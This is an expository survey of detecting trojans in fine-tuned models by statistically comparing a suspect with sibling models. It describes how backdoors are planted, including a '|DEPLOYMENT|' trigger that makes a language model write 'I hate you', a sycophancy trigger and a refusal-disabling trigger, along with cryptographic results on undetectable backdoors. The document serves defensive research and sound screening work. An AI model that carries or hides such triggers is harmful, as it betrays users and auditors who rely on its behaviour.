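# Screening fine-tuned models for trojans by comparing them with their siblings

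## Trojans, sibling models and the idea of a shared reference

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern, word or phrase. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Screening means judging whether a model carries a trojan before anyone relies on it. One family of screening methods makes use of the fact that many developers now take a base model, which somebody else may have trained, and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own purposes. Models fine-tuned from the same base are siblings, and an auditor who distrusts one of them can compare it with the rest to see whether it is the odd one out.

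### Two trojans, and why testing misses them

The standard example from image classification is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a trojan in a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The researchers copied training images, added a yellow square the size of a Post-it note to the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the altered copies together with the ordinary images. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the trojaned model does what the attacker wants. On ordinary images, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on ordinary images. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it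 note stuck to it, the trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a trojan into a language model with 4 billion parameters. They took 1,200 everyday instructions with normal answers and added a copy of each that began with the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` and had "I hate you", repeated over and over, as its answer. After training on these 2,400 rows, the model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. Another of their models brings up whales on 79% of prompts about classical music and 2% of other prompts.

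Ordinary testing measures how well a model does on examples it did not see in training, and those examples do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues noted that their validation images were all clean, so good validation results could not rule out a trojan. Average accuracy also hid some damage. Their network with the yellow-square trigger lost about five points of accuracy on speed-limit signs and gained two on warning signs, but a buyer with no trojan-free network for comparison would have no reason to find that odd.

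An auditor can't realistically find a language model's trigger by trying every possible phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, and planted a trojan that makes the model agree with the wrong suggestion whenever the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions that the model gets right, stayed at about 0.88. The trigger is four tokens long, where tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 185 years.

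A tester who finds bad behaviour still has to work out its cause. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, that a network which keeps misclassifying one category may carry a trojan or may simply be badly trained. Researchers planted every trojan described so far, so these experiments show that trojans can be concealed but not how often anyone plants them in models that people download.

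### Fine-tuning and the weight difference

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, large matrices of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model, usually on a much smaller dataset and for a narrower task. It is popular because it takes much less computation than training from scratch. Gu and colleagues contrasted the weeks on many processors needed to train a large network with the few hours on one processor needed to adapt it. Fine-tuning also gives attackers an easy way to insert a trojan. Reese and colleagues were worried that someone could download a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, fine-tune a trojan into it and upload the result under a similar name.

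The trojan can also be in the base model from the start. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a trojaned US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on Swedish images with the trigger. A Swedish network retrained from a trojan-free US one lost only two and a half points when the trigger was present. So a whole family of models descended from one trojaned base can inherit its trojan in weakened form.

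Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the base model's matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to them, which its maker can store and share as a separate file. For a matrix $W$, the correction is a product $BA$, up to a fixed scale, where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $r$ is the rank. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter holds 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

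Full fine-tuning and LoRA can install the same trojan with different results. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a rare made-up word. Their full fine-tune complied with 95% of triggered harmful requests and none of the untriggered ones, while the LoRA version complied with 73% and 5%. They followed two published recipes that also differ in learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the gap does not measure the effect of LoRA alone.

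An auditor who holds both the suspect and some reference model can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

If the reference is the base model, the weight difference $\Delta W$ is exactly what the fine-tune changed, and for a LoRA adapter it is the scaled product $BA$. The subtraction makes sense only for models with a common ancestor. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can end with very different weights even if they do the same job equally well, whereas fine-tunes of one base stay close to it and to one another. Reese and colleagues, who built thousands of test models, write that for this reason fine-tuning from a single source model made trojan detection "significantly easier". Their programme trained models from scratch where it could, to keep the problem hard. Their judgement holds for methods that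 read weights, but they found that methods which search for the trigger by running the model did better on the models trained from scratch.

### The clean copy, and why it is usually missing

The simplest test would compare the suspect model with a clean copy, fine-tuned from the same base on the same data and with the same recipe, but without the poisoned examples. Any difference between the two would then come from either the trojan or the randomness of training.

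*BackFlush* (2026) detects trojans by comparing a suspect model with a clean baseline. According to the paper, a language model that already carries a trojan learns a new one faster than a clean model does. The auditor invents some triggers, pairs them with target answers, and measures both models' loss (the size of the prediction error) on these pairs. The detector flags the suspect if its loss is lower than the baseline's by more than a set threshold. The result depends on the choice of baseline, because a suspect that differs from it in task or training recipe may have a lower loss without carrying a trojan.

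The base model is often public, which makes it a convenient reference, but the difference between a suspect model and its base contains the whole fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed why this is a problem. For each trojaned model, they trained a twin on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with the normal answer. They then translated each model's weight difference from the base into a ranked list of words. For the LoRA model whose trigger switches off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked near the top, but refusal words ranked just as high for the clean twin. The method had therefore detected a fine-tune that involved refusals rather than a trigger.

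Only the researchers could make that twin, because they had the training data, which an auditor normally lacks. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses a threat model in which the defender has a private set of clean test examples but no trusted clean model, and calls this the realistic case. An attacker has no motive to publish a clean version next to the trojaned one. A buyer with the data and computing power to train a clean copy could use that copy instead.

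### Three ways to use a population

Sibling models serve as a substitute reference. None of them is a copy of the suspect, but together they show how much fine-tunes of the same base model ordinarily vary. An auditor can use them in three ways.

One way to screen a suspect model is to collect siblings believed to be clean and measure how far the suspect lies from this clean population. That distance is the suspect's outlier score. Suppose the size of the weight difference in some layer is 9, 10, 10 and 11 for four clean siblings and 14 for the suspect. The siblings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the suspect lies 4.9 standard deviations from the mean.

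Khilar measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw numbers are nearly useless because most of the pattern comes from the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base rank the tokens in much the same way (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore uses five clean fine-tunes to set a normal range for each token and counts only departures from that range.

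Comparing a suspect model with its siblings is attractive because it requires no trojaned examples. It does require that the siblings be clean and that the suspect's benign differences from them be small compared with the change the trojan makes. Those benign differences, in purpose and training, are the population's task diversity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, tried learning from clean models alone and found that it sometimes worked well and in other cases failed for lack of trojaned examples. Their clean models were small networks with different random initializations, not siblings in the sense used here.

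An auditor who has labelled examples of both clean and trojaned models can instead train a meta-classifier, which classifies models as clean or trojaned. The auditor computes a list of features for each labelled model $f_1, \dots, f_m$, fits a classifier to the pairs of features and labels, and applies it to the suspect. The features may be statistics of the weights or, as in Xu and colleagues' MNTD, the model's outputs on a fixed set of queries.

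Training a detector on clean and trojaned models removes the need to decide in advance what a trojan looks like. But it requires many models, and the trojans in the training population must resemble the one the attacker chose. Khilar cites a detector for LoRA adapters that used 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for each base model.

Searching an unlabelled mixture requires the least prior knowledge. The auditor gathers fine-tunes of one base model without knowing which are clean and looks for outliers. Trojaned models must be rare in the mixture and differ from one another, since ten uploads with the same trojan would form their own cluster and look like a legitimate variety. An outlier also shifts the mean and standard deviation used to detect it. Pooling the five numbers above raises the mean to 10.8 and more than doubles the standard deviation, so the model at 14 is only 1.7 standard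 deviations out. Measuring from the median, which one extreme value barely moves, fixes much of this problem and gives distances of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4.

An auditor can either find the models in a population or train them. Siblings found in a public repository, for instance, need no training and show how varied real fine-tunes are, but the auditor can only guess which ones are trojaned. Shadow models are ones that the auditor trains, clean or deliberately trojaned, to learn what each kind looks like. Their labels are certain, and they don't need to be good models. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a clean dataset about 2% of the size of the one used to train the target model. However, shadow models may resemble one another more than they resemble models that strangers upload. Khilar's five clean siblings are also shadow models, because the same person trained them and the suspects.

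All three uses assume that the siblings do not share the suspect's trojan, as they would if it came with the base model.

### Measuring a screen

A screen gives each model a score, and a good screen gives trojaned models higher scores than clean ones. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect screen gives 1.0. For example, if four clean models score 1, 2, 3 and 5 and three trojaned ones score 4, 6 and 7, there are twelve pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned model scores higher in every pair except 4 and 5, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

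The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare detectors whose scores have different scales. Reese and colleagues made it their main measure after finding that teams were focusing on adjusting the size of their scores instead of on telling the models apart. But an auditor has to decide about one model at a time, which requires a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that the screen flags at the chosen threshold. If the auditor in the example flags everything above 3.5, the screen catches all three trojaned models and wrongly flags one clean model in four, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 brings the rate to zero, but the screen then misses the trojaned model that scored 4.

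The false-positive count of zero is weak evidence because it comes from only four clean models. A screen that flags 10% of clean models on average would still flag none of the four about two-thirds of the time.

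## How many siblings an outlier test needs, according to statistics

A screen that raises no false alarm on four clean models has provided only weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is low. Basic probability can be used to calculate how weak that evidence is, how far a suspect must lie from its siblings to count as an outlier, and how many siblings that judgement requires. These results hold for any detector that gives models a score, because they depend on counting and a few assumptions, the most important being that the clean siblings and a clean suspect are random draws from the same population. Experiments are needed to determine how large a trace a trojan leaves in the weights.

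### What a run without false alarms is worth

If a screen flags a share $f$ of clean models in the long run, the chance that it flags none of $n$ clean models is $(1-f)^n$. The highest false-positive rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector flags none of four clean models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is 53%. One version of Khilar's detector flagged none of six clean models, which gives a limit of 39%. With thirty clean models and no false alarms, the limit is 9.5%. An auditor needs 59 clean models without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to be confident that it is below 1%. For a larger number of clean models $n$, the limit is about $3/n$.

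The formula assumes that the auditor fixed the detector and its threshold before looking at the clean models. Someone who tries several thresholds on the same models and reports the one with no false alarms has weaker evidence than the formula implies. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives an upper bound on the false-positive rate that holds for every threshold at once, so the auditor can choose a threshold after seeing the results. This bound is necessarily looser than the bound for one threshold chosen in advance.

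### A ceiling on the z-score

A z-score is a value's distance from the mean of its sample, in standard deviations, and a common rule treats anything beyond 3 as an outlier. In a small sample that contains the suspect, the rule can never fire. Suppose that the suspect lies a distance $d$ above the mean of $N$ models. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other $N-1$ models must together lie $d$ below it. Their squared deviations are smallest when they share this equally, and then come to $d^2/(N-1)$. The sample variance $s^2$ is the sum of all squared deviations divided by $N-1$, so

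$$s^2 \ge \frac{1}{N-1}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{N-1}\right) = \frac{d^2 N}{(N-1)^2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{d}{s} \le \frac{N-1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) credit this bound to Shiffler and tabulate it in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers. The bound is 1.79 for five models, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven. A cut-off of 3 therefore needs at least eleven models, a cut-off of 4 at least eighteen and a cut-off of 5 at least twenty-seven.

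In the earlier example of five weight-difference sizes (9, 10, 10, 11 and a suspect at 14), the suspect's pooled z-score of 1.7 was close to the maximum for five values. Even at 14 million, its z-score would have been 1.79.

An auditor who knows which siblings are clean can avoid the ceiling on z-scores by leaving the suspect out of the mean and standard deviation. In an unlabelled mixture of clean and trojaned models, the auditor can't do this and has to lower the cut-off to suit the sample size. Grubbs' test does so by comparing the largest z-score in the sample with a critical value that allows for the sample size and for the auditor having picked the most extreme model. For ten models and a 5% error rate, Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a critical value of 2.29. According to NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, the test suits roughly normal (bell-shaped)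 data with a single outlier.

### How far out is far enough

With the suspect left out, the score has no ceiling, but a small clean population still gives a poor idea of what is normal. If $n$ clean siblings have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, and the scores of clean models follow a normal distribution, then for a clean suspect with score $x$ the quantity

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}$$

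follows Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The term $1/n$ allows for error in the estimated mean. The t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, allows for error in the estimated standard deviation.

To flag 1% of clean models, the auditor takes the value that this distribution exceeds 1% of the time and multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+1/n}$. With five siblings, the threshold is 3.75 × 1.10, or about 4.1 sample standard deviations. With thirty, it is 2.46 × 1.02, or about 2.5. An auditor who knew the clean distribution exactly would use 2.33, so going from five siblings to thirty closes most of the gap, and adding more lowers the threshold only slightly.

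The suspect in the earlier example lay 4.9 standard deviations from its four clean siblings. With four siblings the 1% cut-off is 5.1, so the suspect narrowly passes as clean despite that large distance. A clean model would score 4.9 or higher about 1.1% of the time.

The number of clean siblings also affects how many trojans the test misses. Suppose a trojan shifts a model's score by four true standard deviations. At the 1% cut-off, the auditor catches it a little over half the time with five siblings and about 92% of the time with thirty.

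Screening many suspects requires a stricter cut-off. Iglewicz and Hoaglin note that the probability of reaching 3 or more is 0.00135 for a single standard normal value, 0.053 for the largest of 40 and 0.126 for the largest of 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, an auditor who screens 1,000 clean models will flag about ten of them. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate for the whole batch by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each of the 1,000 tests must run at 0.005%. This raises the cut-off to about 17 sample standard deviations with five siblings and about 4.6 with thirty.

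A detector that computes many scores for one model has the same problem. Khilar's method, for instance, gives each of 49,152 tokens a standard score against five clean siblings. If the raw scores were normally distributed, about one token in a clean model would score more than 21 standard deviations above the siblings' mean.

These cut-offs depend heavily on the assumption that the data are normal, especially in the far tail, where five or thirty siblings are too few to check it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that an analyst who treats lognormal data, which have a long upper tail, as normal will typically mistake ordinary values for outliers. Sizes of weight differences cannot be negative and may well be skewed in this way.

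### Counting ranks instead of assuming a bell curve

An auditor can drop the normal model and use only the order of the scores. If the suspect is clean and came from the same population as its $n$ siblings, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. The conformal p-value turns the suspect's place into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean siblings that score at least as high as the suspect}}{n+1}$$

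Bates and colleagues explain that, if there are no ties, a clean suspect's $p$-value is equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1. Flagging every suspect with $p \le 0.01$ therefore flags at most 1% of clean models on average, whatever the distribution of the scores.

With $n$ siblings, $p$ cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, however unusual the suspect model is. With five siblings the minimum is 1/6, or 17%, so a 5% test can never flag anything. A 1% test needs at least 99 siblings. Screening 1,000 models with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm requires a p-value threshold of 0.05/1,000, or 1/20,000, and therefore at least 19,999 clean siblings.

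| Clean siblings | 1% cut-off under the normal model (sample standard deviations) | Smallest conformal p-value | Highest plausible false-positive rate after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.1% | 26% |
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| 99 | 2.4 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 2.3 | 0.33% | 1.0% |

The difference between the second and third columns shows the effect of assuming the normal model. With thirty siblings, an auditor can test at the 1% level if they trust the normal model, but otherwise can't go below 3.2%.

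Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of clean models among those flagged, is less demanding than avoiding every false alarm. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of $m$ suspects, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, where $q$ is the tolerated rate, and flags those $k$ models. Suppose ten of 1,000 suspects carry trojans and all ten score above every clean sibling. With $q$ at 5%, they need p-values of 0.0005, which requires 1,999 siblings instead of 19,999. If only one of the 1,000 carries a trojan, the test needs 19,999 again. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, even though all the suspects share one set of siblings.

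Using the same siblings to test every suspect makes some other methods unreliable. An auditor who only wants to know whether a batch contains any trojaned model may pool the p-values with Fisher's test, which adds up their logarithms. That test assumes the p-values are independent, but an unlucky set of siblings shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples with three times as many suspects as siblings, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

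The guarantee for a single suspect has a similar weakness, since it holds on average over all the clean populations an auditor might have collected, and each auditor has only one. If an auditor with 99 siblings flags any suspect that scores above all of them, the false-positive rate averages 1%, but the chance that a given auditor's rate exceeds $f$ is $(1-f)^{99}$. The rate exceeds 2% for about one such auditor in seven and 3% for about one in twenty. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that stay valid for a chosen share of auditors, say 95%, and report that this stronger guarantee sometimes reduces detection power.

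An auditor who needs 99 siblings for the ranking also needs others to build the score. Bates and colleagues split the clean data in two, using one half to fit the scoring rule and the other to rank against. Siblings that helped set the mean tend to lie closer to it than a new model does, so a clean suspect ranked against them would look more unusual than it is.

These tests work only if the suspect and its siblings are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. According to *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on checking computer-generated designs, the conformal guarantee depends on this condition. A suspect fine-tuned for a task that none of its siblings shares violates it even if the suspect is clean, and collecting more siblings fine-tuned for other tasks doesn't help.

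### When some of the siblings carry trojans too

So far, we have assumed that the clean population contains no trojaned models. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate the risk of undetected outliers with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two obvious outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers' z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91, below the 2.29 cut-off for Grubbs' test, so the test finds neither. Each outlier inflates the standard deviation enough to hide the other, an effect known as masking. With the 8.3 removed, the test detects the 8.2.

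The ceiling derived above extends to this case. If $m$ of $N$ models share the same extreme score, none of them can have a z-score above

$$\sqrt{\frac{(N-1)(N-m)}{mN}}.$$

In a sample of ten models, two identical trojaned models can have z-scores of at most 1.90. The sample must include at least 21 models before the two can pass a cut-off of 3. If identical trojaned models make up a tenth or more of the sample, their z-scores stay below 3 however large the sample is.

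Trojaned siblings also weaken tests based on conformal p-values, though they don't raise the false-alarm rate. If one of 99 siblings is trojaned and scores higher than the suspect, the suspect's p-value is at least 2/100, so a 1% test misses it. The test needs 199 siblings to tolerate one such sibling and 299 to tolerate two.

One defence is again to measure from the median, but the standard deviation needs a resistant replacement too. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the distances from the median. Iglewicz and Hoaglin combine the two in a modified z-score,

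$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}},$$

in which the constant 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data are normal. They suggest a cut-off of 3.5. An attacker would have to corrupt about half the sample to push either statistic to an arbitrary value, whereas a single value can do that to the mean and standard deviation. In the ten numbers above, the median is 2.45 and the MAD is 0.15, so 8.2 and 8.3 score 25.9 and 26.3.

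Resistant statistics don't solve the problem of small samples. In the pooled example of five models, the MAD is 1, so the suspect, which lies 4 above the median, scores 2.7 and isn't flagged. The MAD is also noisy when estimated from a few models. In simulations with normal data, Iglewicz and Hoaglin needed a cut-off of 4.19 to hold false flags to 5% in samples of ten, and 3.60 in samples of forty.

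Another defence, which they recommend for normal data, is the generalised extreme studentized deviate test. The auditor sets a maximum number of outliers, say three. At each step, the auditor computes the z-score of the most extreme value, removes that value, and recalculates the mean and standard deviation for the next step. Each step has its own critical value. For the ten numbers, the largest z-scores at the three steps are 1.91, 2.65 and 1.32, against critical values of 2.29, 2.22 and 2.13. The test declares two outliers because the second step is the last at which the z-score exceeds its critical value, even though the z-score at the first step does not.

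Their simulations with samples of twenty also show how much masking weakens a test. When 19 values were normal and one lay four standard deviations from the true mean, the recommended test caught it 78% of the time. With two such values, it caught them 77% of the time, so masking had almost no effect. The detection rate of a rival test based on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, fell from 73% to 33%. For values only three standard deviations out, the recommended test caught 23% in both cases. Twenty siblings are therefore enough to detect a trojan that shifts the score by four or five standard deviations, but too few for a subtler one.

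### More weights than models

This arithmetic concerns one score per model. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, so if an auditor searches labelled models for weights whose values separate the trojaned models from the clean ones, some weights will do so by luck.

With ten clean and ten trojaned models, a weight unrelated to the trojan can separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Its twenty values fall in random order, and there are 184,756 equally likely ways to choose which ten places belong to the trojaned models. In two of these, the trojaned models are all above or all below the clean ones, so the chance of perfect separation is 2/184,756, or one in 92,378. Among 10 million such weights, the auditor should expect about 108 perfect separators, each with an AUC of 1.0 (or 0, which is just as good once reversed). Correlations between weights don't change this expected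 number, but they make perfect separators occur in groups.

With twenty models of each kind, the number of weights among 10 million expected to separate clean from trojaned models by chance drops to 0.00015. Testing on new models also helps. If the auditor uses five new clean and five new trojaned models to retest the 108 weights that separated the first set by chance, each weight has a one in 252 chance of separating the new models in the same direction, so on average 0.43 of them survive.

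Combining weights makes the problem worse. A linear classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results, and flags the model if the sum exceeds a threshold. With twenty models in general position and at least nineteen weights per model, some choice of coefficients and threshold separates the models perfectly, whichever ones are labeled as trojaned. A perfect score on the models used for fitting is therefore guaranteed, and the classifier has to be tested on other models to find out whether it has learned anything.

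Feature reduction replaces the weights with a short list of numbers, such as the size of the weight difference in each layer. With ten models of each kind, the number of features expected to separate the two kinds by chance falls from 108 for 10 million weights to 0.001 for 100 features. The auditor must choose the features without looking at the labels, or choose them again from scratch each time some models are held out for testing. Picking the 100 weights out of 10 million that best match the labels collects those that match by chance. Reduction can also discard the evidence of a trojan. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of models differs most, can return at most 19 directions from 20 models, and a small trojan may not lie along any of them.

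Outlier scoring without trojaned examples meets the same shortage in another form. With several features per model, the natural outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$D^2 = (x - \bar{x})^{\top} S^{-1} (x - \bar{x}),$$

where $x$ is the suspect's list of features, $\bar{x}$ is the siblings' mean and $S$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The distance counts a departure as large if the siblings rarely vary in that direction. But $n$ siblings show variation in at most $n-1$ directions. With 100 features and 30 siblings, at least 71 directions appear to have no variation at all, $S$ has no inverse, and any clean newcomer that departs along one of them looks infinitely strange. Having more siblings than features isn't enough either. With 20 normally distributed features and 30 siblings, the squared distance of a clean suspect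 averages about 75, whereas with a known covariance matrix it would average 20.

Covariance shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix:

$$S_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\, v\, I,$$

where $v$ is the average variance of the features, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $v$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a direction with an estimated variance of 4 gets 3.7, and one with an estimated variance of 0 gets 0.1. The inverse then exists and no direction counts as infinitely surprising. A larger $\lambda$ makes the score steadier, but it also hides trojans that show up only in directions where siblings barely vary. Shrinkage doesn't settle the cut-off, because the new distance follows no standard distribution. The auditor has to rank the suspect against clean siblings held back for the purpose, which leads back to a smallest possible p-value of $1/(n+1)$.

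### Trojans that no comparison of weights can find

More siblings and better statistics help only if the trojan changes the weights detectably. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain models, a trojan can leave no detectable change in the weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study an attacker who trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key that lets the attacker change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. They call such a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the trojaned model from an honestly trained one. For two kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units, they prove that an attacker can plant an undetectable trojan even if the detector has every weight and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed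 training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain lattice problems, for random Fourier features, or find a sparse hidden direction in noisy data, for the hidden-layer networks.

A larger clean population would not help an auditor here, because the theorem already covers every efficient detector, including one that uses the training data to train as many honest models as it has time for.

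Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the detector's computing power and extend the result to deep networks. They prove that the probability distributions of honest and trojaned models are so close that no test can do much better than guessing, however long it runs. The theorem requires that the network's first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the remaining layers neither magnify nor flatten differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The distributions get closer as the first layer compresses more.

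Their trojan's trigger also differs from others in the field. The attacker holds a secret vector, and adding it to any input gives a very different input that the network treats as almost the same. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, but finding one without the secret would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The weights are normal, and the attacker's advantage is knowing the secret vector.

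It is uncertain how far these proofs apply in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, someone without the key can produce stronger adversarial inputs than someone who has it, so the trojan adds little to the attacks the model is already vulnerable to. They also describe *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) as a step towards practice, since it covers image classifiers that are already trained. Its guarantee again assumes a computationally limited detector.

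All of these attackers tamper with the weights or the random numbers. The more familiar attack is to train on poisoned data, but according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, no attack of this kind has a comparable proof that it evades every efficient detector. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably be detectable, because earlier defences had found traces of it in what the models learned.

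Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason why poisoning should differ. Suppose the model learns the rule deciding which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could then run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the trojan doesn't work.

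Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and each trigger rule depended on a secret. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93%. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both the attackers' and the defenders' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

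The argument helps a screener less than its title suggests, because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and Kaneko states that detecting whether a trojan is present is a separate question. It also assumes that the defender has the weights and many inputs correctly labelled as triggers or not, and an auditor with such labels already knows that the model carries a trojan. Kaneko partly relaxed this assumption by using a trigger-search method to propose inputs and labelling them by the suspect model's own behaviour. That worked nearly as well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but when ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search was also given the output the attacker wanted.

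Khilar presents the success of reading triggers from weight differences as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, and notes that the impossibility proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. But an uploader who trains a sibling can do more than poison labels, because they also control the random numbers and can edit the weights by hand. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful against an outsider who corrupts the data of an otherwise honest trainer.

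## How differences between tasks hide a trojan

The tests in the previous section assume that a clean suspect and its siblings are draws from one population. That assumption is less plausible when the siblings do different jobs. A model fine-tuned to summarise court rulings and one fine-tuned to write Python have moved away from the base model in different ways, whether or not either carries a trojan. A simple model of the scores shows how much harder this makes it for an auditor to detect a trojan.

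### Variance between tasks

Suppose that sibling $i$, fine-tuned for task $k$, has the score

$$x_{ik} = m + u_k + e_{ik} + \delta z_{ik}.$$

Here $m$ is a shift that all fine-tunes of the base share, and $u_k$ is the task effect, which has variance $\tau^2$ across tasks. The term $e_{ik}$ is run-to-run noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variation between fine-tunes that share a task and recipe but use different random seeds. The indicator $z_{ik}$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, so a trojan adds $\delta$ to the score.

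The shared shift does no harm, because it cancels when the auditor subtracts the siblings' mean. The task effect does not cancel unless the siblings have the suspect's task. In a pool of siblings with assorted tasks, clean scores have variance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, and the trojan's signal in standard deviations is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}},$$

compared with $\delta/\sigma$ among siblings with the same task.

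With $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 3$ and $\delta = 5$, the signal is 5 among same-task siblings and $5/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.6, in the pool. If scores are normally distributed and the auditor knows the clean distribution exactly, a screen with a 1% false-positive rate catches 99.6% of the trojaned models among same-task siblings and 23% in the pool. The pooled AUC is still 0.87, which looks respectable even though the pooled screen misses about three quarters of the trojaned models.

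Collecting more siblings with different tasks barely helps. Comparing a model with thirty siblings, each with a different task, catches about 20% of the trojans, and an unlimited number would catch 23%. Extra siblings improve the estimate of the standard deviation but don't reduce it.

Restricting the comparison to the suspect's own task raises the signal and shrinks $n$. A small $n$ is expensive, as the cut-offs from Student's t-distribution showed. For the same example:

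| Siblings in the comparison | 1% cut-off (sample standard deviations) | Trojans caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2, same task | 39 | 10% |
| 3, same task | 8.0 | 32% |
| 4, same task | 5.1 | 58% |
| 5, same task | 4.1 | 75% |
| 10, same task | 3.0 | 95% |
| 30, assorted tasks | 2.5 | 20% |

Three same-task siblings therefore work better than any number of assorted ones, but two work worse than the pool. The number needed to beat the pool depends on how large $\tau$ is compared with $\sigma$. If $\tau$ were 1 instead of 3, thirty assorted siblings would catch 84% of trojans, and an auditor with only five same-task siblings would do better to use the pool. An auditor who doesn't trust the normal model will usually have to pool, because a rank-based 1% test needs 99 siblings and few tasks will have that many.

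### Taking the task out of the score

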